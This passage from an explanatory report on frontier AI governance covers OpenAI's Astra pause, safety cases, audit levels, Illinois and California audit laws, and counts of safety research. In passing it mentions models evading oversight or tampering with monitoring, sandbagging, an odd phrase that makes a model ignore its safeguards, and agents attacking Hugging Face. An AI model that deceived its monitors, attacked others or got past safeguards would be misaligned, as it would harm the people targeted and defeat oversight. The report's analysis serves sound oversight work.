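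Astra became a test of these rules on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes what followed. Many Astra workloads stopped until engineers could move them to more secure environments, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, shortly before it began releasing the model to selected customers.

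OpenAI acted in August because Astra *might* have crossed the threshold. A developer that waits for proof of danger would not act on an inconclusive test, but one that acts unless it can rule the danger out would. Suppose the limit in the biology trial were a doubling of novices' success rate. The trial did not show a doubling, so a company that required proof could release the model. But the confidence interval extends to 2.62, so a company that had to rule out a doubling could not. Small, noisy studies are more likely to be inconclusive, which favours the first company and gives the second a good reason to pay for larger studies.

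The thresholds themselves are harder to defend. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that companies had not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds. She mainly examined the first version of Anthropic's framework, which is now old, but the difficulty remains. A capability threshold is justified only if models below it cause acceptably little harm, and checking that requires the same uncertain estimate of harm that the threshold was meant to avoid.

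Developers can also move their thresholds. Casper and Mindermann note that some companies have revised their frameworks after a model crossed an earlier limit, or when new regulations took effect. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI was looking to develop its framework further after the Astra finding. A revision may be an honest correction, since people learn what a threshold means in practice only when a model reaches it, or it may be a way to avoid the consequences of crossing it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which unless the company publishes its reasons.

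Regulation partly limits this freedom. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

### The safety case

Other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, put this kind of evidence together in a safety case, an argument that a system is safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that AI companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves and that governments could use them too. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic wrote that the conclusion should ideally be an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

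A safety case begins with a claim about one system in one setting, for example that releasing this model to paying customers will not add more than a stated amount of risk. The writers break the claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. All six activities can contribute, as in this illustration:

| Activity | Claim it could support | What would undermine the claim |
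|---|---|---|
| Risk-capability analysis | The model adds little to what novices can already do | Better elicitation reveals more ability |
| Red-teaming | Skilled attackers with a stated budget and level of access did not get through | A new kind of attack |
| Adversarial testing | The safeguards fail no more often than a stated rate | Different requests or a more accurate judge |
| Safety training | The model rarely gives dangerous help or acts without permission | Signs that it recognised the tests |
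| Detection | Monitors catch most of what the training misses | Both layers fail on the same requests |
| Certification | An outside body has checked the evidence against a standard | The developer has since changed the model |

The rows depend on each other, which a reader can see in a safety case but not in six separate reports. If the model could not help an attacker at all, weak safeguards would hardly matter. Once evaluators can no longer rule out dangerous abilities, most of the argument has to rest on safeguards, and the quality of the red-teaming matters much more.

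On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea from release to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. According to the Indian Express, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

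*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail. The documentation should cover the model's alignment, the containment of its working environment and live monitoring. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run should stop automatically. OpenAI should also have a plan for pausing every affected run when a new problem, such as a security hole, invalidates the argument. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it announced them.

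### Does the argument come after the decision?

A safety case may just rationalise a decision the developer has already made. The developer writes the case, chooses the claims and the evidence, and loses money if the case concludes that the system is not safe enough. The uncertainties in the risk model are so large that a motivated writer can pick a convenient value for each factor and reach almost any total without lying. A long, well-organised document might then make outsiders more confident than the evidence justifies.

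thezvi welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and distrusts arguments that answer a list of known risks one by one. Such a list cannot include a danger that nobody has thought of, and a more capable model is more likely to pose one.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that companies will make these decisions anyway, and that a written argument is easier to criticise than an unwritten judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) approaches the subject from safety engineering and law. It describes safety cases as defensible arguments, which implies that somebody can challenge them. If a company states that 50 people a year will try an attack, a critic can ask where the number came from.

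OpenAI's guidelines make some provision for this. According to 卜, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which includes an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that more than one layer of management can stop a run.

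These measures answer the objection only if people use them. A dissent written by a colleague is better than none, but the colleague works for the same company and may own shares in it. A team that has to state in advance which results would stop a run has much less room to explain them away afterwards. The best evidence would be a run or release that a company stopped because the argument failed. GPT-6.1 Astra comes fairly close, since poor results in alignment tests led OpenAI to give up a planned product. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described that decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a model that its customers wanted.

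## What can be certified about an AI system today?

The developer writes its own safety case, so a hospital or a regulator may want someone else to check the claims before relying on them. Outside bodies can already certify some AI products and how a company manages its AI work. There is no established way to certify that a particular version of a leading general-purpose model is safe, and the laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 do not provide for such certification.

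### Four terms and four objects

A standard is a document that sets requirements, such as repeating safety tests after every update to an AI system. In an audit, someone checks the developer's records or systems against such requirements and reports the findings. A certificate states that the developer or its product meets the standard, and accreditation gives a buyer, such as a hospital, a reason to trust whoever issued the certificate. Each of these can exist without the others. For example, an audit can end in a list of problems and no certificate, and a company can follow a standard without any outsider checking.

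It also matters what the certificate is about.

| Object | What a certificate can establish | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management process | The company has procedures for handling AI risks and follows them | ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a given model is safe |
| Product | The product meets set requirements for its intended use | Some high-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Other uses and later changes |
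| Model version | This version passed stated tests under stated conditions | No established scheme | Inputs and attacks that nobody tried |
| Person | Someone has shown certain knowledge or skill | A professional examination for auditors | Whether that person does a particular job well |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI work. Companies set many of their own objectives under it, so two companies with the same certificate may accept quite different levels of risk. A hospital can learn from the certificate that somebody at the developer is responsible for retesting the model after updates, but not how the model did in the tests.

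The EU AI Act treats certain AI systems as products. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, providers do this assessment themselves, so it is not certification in the sense used here. An independent "notified body" must take part in some cases, including certain biometric systems and many medical devices. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

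These duties are not yet in force. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act sets separate obligations for general-purpose models, which do not include a conformity assessment. A hospital may therefore one day buy a certified diagnostic tool that runs on an uncertified model.

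### Three million clean tests

A certificate for a model version would ideally put a limit on how often the model fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small p, n × p ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A claim of fewer than one failure in a million therefore needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

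Systems that meet the standard would often fail such a test. Suppose a model's true rate is one failure in 2 million trials, half the rate the standard allows. We would expect 1.5 failures in 3 million trials, and the chance of seeing none is only about 22%. To have a 90% chance of passing, the model would need a true rate of roughly one failure in 28 million.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 3,000 scenarios and have a program reword each one 1,000 times, they get 3 million trials. But if all the rewordings of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, the 3 million trials provide little more evidence than 3,000 would, which is enough to support a failure rate below one in 1,000.

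The number of tests is probably not the main obstacle, at least when each test is a short conversation. A developer that updates its model every two weeks and repeats all the tests each time would have to run about 2.5 per second, which is well within a large company's means. Running that many tests on agents is much harder. If each test is a task that takes the agent an hour, the developer would need about 9,000 copies running around the clock.

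Making the trials resemble real use is harder still. The hospital's nurses will write hurried notes, abbreviate drug names and ask about patients with several conditions at once. Testing the assistant on three million tidy medical exam questions would show very little about how often it fails on the nurses' messages. Real conversations from the hospital would be better evidence, but they contain private information and do not exist until the hospital starts using the system.

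The system may change after the trials. The model may be updated, or the hospital may connect the same model to its prescription software. A wrong sentence that a doctor would have noticed on the screen can then become a wrong order at the pharmacy. The trials did not include the prescription software, so their results don't establish an upper limit on how often this happens.

Deliberate attackers are a different problem because they choose their inputs. Suppose an odd phrase makes the model ignore its safeguards, and ordinary users type it once in 10 million requests. The model meets the one-in-a-million standard, but an attacker who finds the phrase may succeed every time. For deliberate attacks, a certificate can at most record that a particular team did not find a way past the safeguards with a stated amount of time and access.

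### The frontier auditing proposal

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) hold that outsiders need to examine the company as well as the model. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification of developers' safety and security claims by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover risks from misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

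The argument for auditing the whole company is that an auditor can assess one component correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. A developer may tightly control its public product while its staff use a more capable internal version with fewer restrictions. It may also store the model's weights carelessly, in which case a thief could run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. In principle, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level does not mean the safeguards are good. The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the upper three levels depend on new investment.

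| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal information | Abilities that are hard to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
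| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety cases; staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
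| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across the infrastructure; inspections at short notice; tests of the hardware | Evasion methods that even well-funded designers of the checks do not know | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. They might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they also repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 is meant to detect most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a company or state that actively tries to cheat, an idea Brundage and colleagues take partly from arms control. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

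At the end of 2025, outside evaluation of AI systems was mostly below the first level, AAL-1. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, contracts were confidential, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators examine them again. Brundage and colleagues count a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. That judgement is not independent, because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the review and several of its staff contributed to the paper. Brundage and colleagues also concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards.

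Companies have good reason to limit access, since an auditor who can copy the weights could leak them. To reduce this risk, a company can bring auditors into its offices and control what they take out. It can also use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where auditors can run tests without seeing the weights and without the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

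Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them changes. They expect some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would therefore review slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year and again after major releases or incidents, and use automated monitoring for everything that changes faster. This would solve much of the problem of updates, but there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

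Alongside the paper, its lead author, Miles Brundage, launched a non-profit to promote these ideas, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). He had worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. Brundage complained that companies "kind of write their own rules" about outside testing. He thinks large customers and insurers could demand audits even if governments do not.

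AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. Two of that company's staff also contributed to the paper. More audits would presumably help its business, so the paper's claims about insurance deserve close scrutiny. This interest has less bearing on the analysis of what each level can miss, which makes the lower levels look rather weak.

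### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require audits but not certificates. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law made Illinois the third US state, after California and New York, to put safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year.

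The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with these and related duties.

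The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes the methods, any material deviations and the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation.

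These reports have important limits. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes bad advice given to one patient at a time. Developers also set their own risk thresholds, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a lax framework. The Act does not expressly require the auditor to test a model.

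California is doing nearly the opposite by setting up official recognition for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The final text of one, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency will consider their technical expertise, methods and independence, and must also develop procedures for suspending them. This is close to accreditation, but the law states that it does not oblige any developer to undergo an audit, and that the state does not endorse any AI system.

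The companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must not negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing, and the public can report misconduct. Registration identifies auditors and holds them to rules of conduct, but it is weaker evidence of skill than a designation under SB 813.

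A 2025 version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. A later draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Neither idea is in the final law, which makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit but not conclusive. That seems right for now, because the presumption would have shifted the burden of proof to injured people on the basis of a certificate that current tests can't really support.

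### Is certification premature?

Citizen Portal reports that while California was considering its registry, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill, AB 1405, "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and a way to judge auditors. She expected a registry without clear standards to lead to questionable audits and cause distrust. The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but Brundage and colleagues, who want many more audits, agree that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. Illinois nevertheless tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", so auditors have to work out what those standards are for a frontier model.

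Too much trust is at least as dangerous as distrust. Brundage and colleagues note that the public tends to believe a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their task as more limited. The collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed how harmful this misunderstanding can be. The hospital's managers could easily make the same mistake with a redacted report that finds "substantial compliance", particularly if the developer quotes those words in its advertising.

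Auditors' independence is also in doubt. Other professions often consider a firm too dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for six equally large AI companies would get about 17% of its fees from each. Illinois bans payment by results, but an auditor there can still hope to be hired again next year. Auditors can also depend on a company's resources. METR investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and a model from the same family as the attackers. METR might not have been able to investigate without that help, but few outsiders could repeat the work without OpenAI's cooperation.

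Supporters reply that auditing improves with practice. At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which he said businesses could not work without, and called the bill a good first step. There is some historical support for this view. US drug makers could sell a medicine without prior approval until after a toxic product killed over 100 people in 1937, and waiting for perfect methods in AI could mean waiting for a similar disaster. Outside testing has already been useful. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

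This is a strong argument for audits but a much weaker one for certificates. An auditor with crude criteria can still find an unprotected server or a test that the company never ran, and the company can then fix the problem. A certificate is useful to the hospital only if meeting its criteria is good evidence that the system is safe. It therefore makes sense to require audits first and delay certificates for model versions until auditors have learned which findings predict trouble.

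Practice improves the auditing profession only if auditors can learn from each other's work. The Illinois law helps by requiring companies to publish audit methods along with the findings. However, companies may redact trade secrets and security details, and the state's unredacted copies are exempt from freedom of information requests. If companies redact heavily, auditors will repeat mistakes that others have already made.

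### Why technical agendas leave it out

Experiments cannot answer many of the hardest questions about certification, such as who pays the auditor, who is liable when a certified system causes harm, and who can withdraw a certificate from a powerful company. These questions are for lawyers, economists and legislators, so certification usually appears in policy agendas. Academic incentives are probably another reason, since a new attack or test makes a better paper than a carefully worded requirement.

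The technical work that certification needs is done in other subfields, by people who may not think of themselves as working on certification. Secure enclaves belong to computer security, and detecting whether a model is sandbagging belongs to evaluation or interpretability. For the two highest assurance levels, researchers would also have to develop reliable ways to account for a company's computing power, so that auditors could notice undisclosed training runs.

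Some questions don't belong clearly to either group. Regulators can't sensibly decide which updates should void a certificate until they know how often updates change the result of a safety test. Researchers could measure this by applying a series of typical updates to one model and repeating the same audit after each. If small updates almost never changed the result, a certificate could reasonably remain valid after them, and the hospital would not need a new one every two weeks.

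## How much research does each kind of work get?

Certification barely appears in the technical agendas, but an agenda lists what its writers want done, which may differ a lot from the work under way. Nobody keeps a register of AI safety projects, so people measure the field by counting papers, staff or money. The available counts all show that interpretability and red-teaming get a lot of attention. The counts vary widely for dangerous-capability tests and detection, apparently because much of that work is never presented at a scientific conference.

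### Ten conferences, six years

The largest recent count is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which examines whether safety research deals with racial harm. Silva and Oduro collected the papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics.

A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the 69,290 papers into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. In doubtful cases it had to choose safety or ethics, so that a later step could remove mistakes. This produced 3,172 candidate safety papers. A related model then judged how central safety was to each candidate, dropped those that mentioned it only in passing, and gave each of the remaining 2,182 papers one main topic from a list of 19.

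By this count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The three largest topics, interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398), make up 72% of the total. The smallest topics include scheming and deception (14), dangerous-capability evaluation (11) and biological risk (1).

The 19 topics form seven groups, which cut across the six activities. Red-teaming is grouped with adversarial robustness, so attacks and defences are together. Detection is split between two groups, with monitoring (18 papers) alongside interpretability and safeguards (124) alongside evaluations. Detection makes up about 6.5% of safety papers, but less than 1% if only monitoring is counted. Auditing (13) is in the same group as safeguards and dangerous-capability evaluation. Alignment training is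 the only topic in a group called "capability control and unlearning", so the count can't separate teaching a model to refuse from removing its knowledge.

The mix of topics also changed between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability and monitoring together fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, while the three groups covering attacks, defences, training and evaluation rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro describe this as a move from understanding models to attacking and constraining them, and link it to the spread of chat models.

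The field was tiny in 2020, so a smaller percentage now doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. Interpretability and monitoring went from 19 papers to about 417. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, went from 6 papers to about 8, even though its share dropped from 17.6% to 0.6%.

### How firm are these numbers?

The least reliable step is the filter that removed almost a third of the candidates. Silva and Oduro had a second language model, from a different family, repeat the work on a sample. The two models agreed on 85% of the filter's decisions, but most candidates pass the filter, so even careless models would often agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

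κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means that the two models agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree. The reported value for the filter is 0.46, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement about 72% of the time:

(0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

The models' agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect, a level researchers conventionally call moderate. One of the two authors also reviewed 34 of the disagreements about the filter and agreed with the study's main model in 29. This is reassuring, but reviewing disagreements can't reveal cases where both models made the same mistake.

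In every year, the share of candidates was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the share of confirmed papers. Silva and Oduro infer that the filter did not create the upward trend. They are right that the share rose, but the filter greatly affects the size of the increase. If we add 1.5 points at both ends, safety went from about 2% of papers to about 8%, a fourfold rise, while the filtered figures show a thirteenfold rise. Most of the difference comes from 2020, when few of the candidates treated safety as a main goal.

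The definition of safety matters even more. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow one, centred on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, because companies' safety frameworks use it. Roytburg and Miller had used a broader definition in an earlier classification. Of 1,882 papers that they counted as safety research, Silva and Oduro classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

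The rules for borderline cases also favour some topics. Research on attacks counts as safety if the target is a language model or an agent, but as reliability if it is a narrow image classifier. If a researcher attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025, only her later work would count as safety, even though she had only changed her target. Such changes probably account for part of the rise in safety papers. The rules are more generous to interpretability, where a paper that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason can count even if it studies a toy model. The total of 761 would presumably be lower under a stricter rule.

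ETO defines safety research differently from Silva and Oduro. Its definition includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, so a paper on bias in hiring software counts as safety research for ETO but normally as ethics for Silva and Oduro. ETO also searched more articles, running a classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its database. The classifier used keyword rules and similar heuristics, and ETO kept only rules that flagged articles correctly at least 74% of the time. Totals from ETO and from Silva and Oduro can therefore differ several-fold even if both are accurate.

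Small counts are particularly uncertain. Agreement between the two language models was high for broad groups (κ = 0.83), but Silva and Oduro do not report it for individual topics. If 1% of the papers classed as interpretability were really about monitoring, the monitoring count would rise from 18 to about 26. The gap between auditing (13 papers) and dangerous-capability evaluation (11) is too small to justify ranking one above the other.

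The choice of sources probably affects capability tests most. Silva and Oduro did not include workshops, journals, preprints, company reports, forum posts or reports from government institutes. They also left out the separate dataset and benchmark tracks at some conferences, where one would expect to find many new tests.

### Posts, people and a different picture

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes blog and forum posts as well as papers, and estimates how many full-time staff work on most of its agendas. The table pairs the closest headings from the two sources. The conference figures cover six years, and the other two columns cover the twelve months to November 2025.

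| Activity | Conference papers, 2020–2025 | Papers and posts, 2025 | Estimated staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 422 | 57 | 100+ |
| Adversarial testing | No heading; adversarial robustness has 127 | No heading | No estimate |
| Detection | Safeguards 124, monitoring 18 | Safeguards 6, monitoring of written reasoning 17, lie detectors 11 | 100+, 10–100, 10–50 |
| Safety training | Alignment training 398 | Iterative alignment 18, unlearning 18, data filtering 4 | 500+, 10–50, 10–50 |
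| Risk-capability analysis | Dangerous capabilities 11, biological risk 1 | Capabilities 34, autonomy 13, weapons of mass destruction 6, self-replication 3 | 100+, 10–50, 10–50, 10–20 |
| Certification | Auditing and third-party evaluation 13 | Out of scope | No estimate |

"Iterative alignment" is the survey's name for improving a model by repeatedly adjusting it in response to its outputs. The figure of over 500 staff covers the post-training teams at most large developers. Those teams also make models more useful, so not all their time counts as safety work.

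The two sources differ widely on capability testing. The ten conferences had 35 red-teaming papers for each paper on dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 57 items on red-teaming and 56 on capabilities, autonomy, weapons and self-replication. The 56 is somewhat inflated, because the general list of 34 capability items contains two duplicates, several opinion pieces and a call for grant applications. Even without that list, red-teaming items outnumber the rest by less than 3 to 1.

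A count based on main conference programmes also misses most research on AI control. Control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway. Silva and Oduro found 2 papers on control in six years, whereas the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 22 items in one year. Some of these items are forum posts that nobody would submit to a conference, and others may appear at conferences later.

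Staff numbers show even more clearly that paper counts don't match the amount of work being done. The survey lists 6 outputs and at least 100 staff for safeguards such as classifiers and monitors, but 44 outputs and 50 to 100 staff for sparse coding, an interpretability method that breaks a model's activations down into recognisable features. Sparse coding therefore produced at least seven times as many outputs per person. People who build safeguards spend much of their time on engineering, and their employers have reasons to keep the details from attackers. Interpretability researchers can often work on open models and publish what they find.

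These staff figures are rough. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and gave some very wide ranges, such as 5 to 50 people for control. People can appear under several agendas, so adding up the column would count some of them more than once. The figures are precise enough to show a difference as large as the one between safeguards and sparse coding, but not to show whether more people work on control or on unlearning.

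The survey is also a poor guide to the field's growth. It has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before. According to its *Methodology* page, this is partly due to a more thorough search, and the field grows by an estimated rate of around 20% a year. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers more than doubled over the same period. Both figures could be right if many of the new papers come from machine-learning researchers who have taken up a safety topic without joining a safety organisation.

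### Safety staff at the large companies

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* puts the safety team's share of all staff at five large developers at from under 1% to under 5%. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI.

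Olson's total of 373 is hard to reconcile with over 500 people on iterative alignment alone, even though the second figure covers more companies. Olson probably did not count most post-training staff. That is a reasonable choice, but it excludes the people who train a model to refuse dangerous requests from the count of safety staff. Mentat notes that the column leaves "safety" undefined.

Companies' publication lists are a poor substitute for staff numbers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis of research output at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used a language model to sort titles into safety and other work. It advises readers to discount the difference between DeepMind and the other two, because an entry in DeepMind's index of papers is not equivalent to a post on the front page of a company's website. The index probably gives a better idea of how DeepMind's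 researchers spend their time, since a company that chooses what to feature on its front page can make its research look more or less concerned with safety than it is.

### Money

Funding would be a useful third measure because it covers computing power and outside contractors as well as staff. But the survey does not collate public funding figures, according to its *Methodology* page. Most of its entries name funders, and a few give a sum. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given over $1 million for research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more generally. It also offered $40 million across 21 research areas in a call for proposals. These figures are not enough to rank the six activities by funding.

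Ranking subfields by grants would favour those that depend on charities and governments. It would understate spending on detection, because most of the big developers pay for their own work on safeguards, probably out of ordinary product budgets. Even the developers' total budgets are unclear. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives DeepMind's explicit spending for 2024 as £1.3 billion but adds that this leaves out most of the real cost, such as the computing power for its Gemini models.

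### Which areas are neglected?

An area is neglected if it gets little work compared with what it needs. Paper counts measure the work imperfectly and don't measure the need. Silva and Oduro observe that control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, although catastrophic risks are central to the field's public case. This is a fair criticism of the conferences, but it overstates the neglect across the whole field, because companies and government institutes run many of the tests in these areas and report them elsewhere. OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, now run to about 60 pages and contain much of its public safety work.

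Capability testing seems to lack independent review. A conference paper goes to reviewers who don't work for the developer, and other researchers can often repeat the experiment. The developer decides what to include in a system card, which usually has no outside reviewers and reports tests that other researchers can't repeat. More conference papers on capability tests would be valuable even if the amount of testing stayed the same.

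Detection has a similar problem. It doesn't seem neglected, since over 100 people work on safeguards, but outsiders see little of what they learn. Giving university researchers access to realistic traffic might change that, but hiring more staff at the companies would not.

Certification is more likely to be truly neglected, although the low numbers are weak evidence about legal and institutional work. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* leaves certification out, and a lawyer writing about auditors' liability would not submit the article to a machine-learning conference. But certifiers also need experiments, for example on the effect of model updates, and these would suit the ten conferences. Only 13 papers in six years covered auditing and third-party evaluation, which suggests that few people are doing such experiments.

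Some kinds of evidence are scarce across all the topics. Nearly 94% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count rely on automated metrics, while about 1% study people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system. Developers may have more of this evidence in private, but risk analysts outside the companies also need it, and they can't get it from more benchmarks.

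## How separate is AI safety from AI ethics, security and safety engineering?

Three other traditions try to prevent harm from technology. AI ethics is mainly about how AI systems affect people and social groups today. Computer security deals with attackers. Safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, deals with accidents in complex systems. Each has its own standards for what counts as harm and what counts as convincing evidence.

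| Tradition | Typical harms | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Misuse, loss of control and other severe harm from highly capable systems | Test scores, successful attacks, measurements inside the model |
| AI ethics | Discrimination, loss of privacy, decisions for which nobody answers | Audits, studies of affected people, statistical tests of fairness |
| Computer security | Someone reads, changes or blocks what they should not | A working attack, activity logs |
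| Safety engineering | Injury or damage, whether or not anyone intended it | Failure rates, accident investigations, tests under operating conditions |

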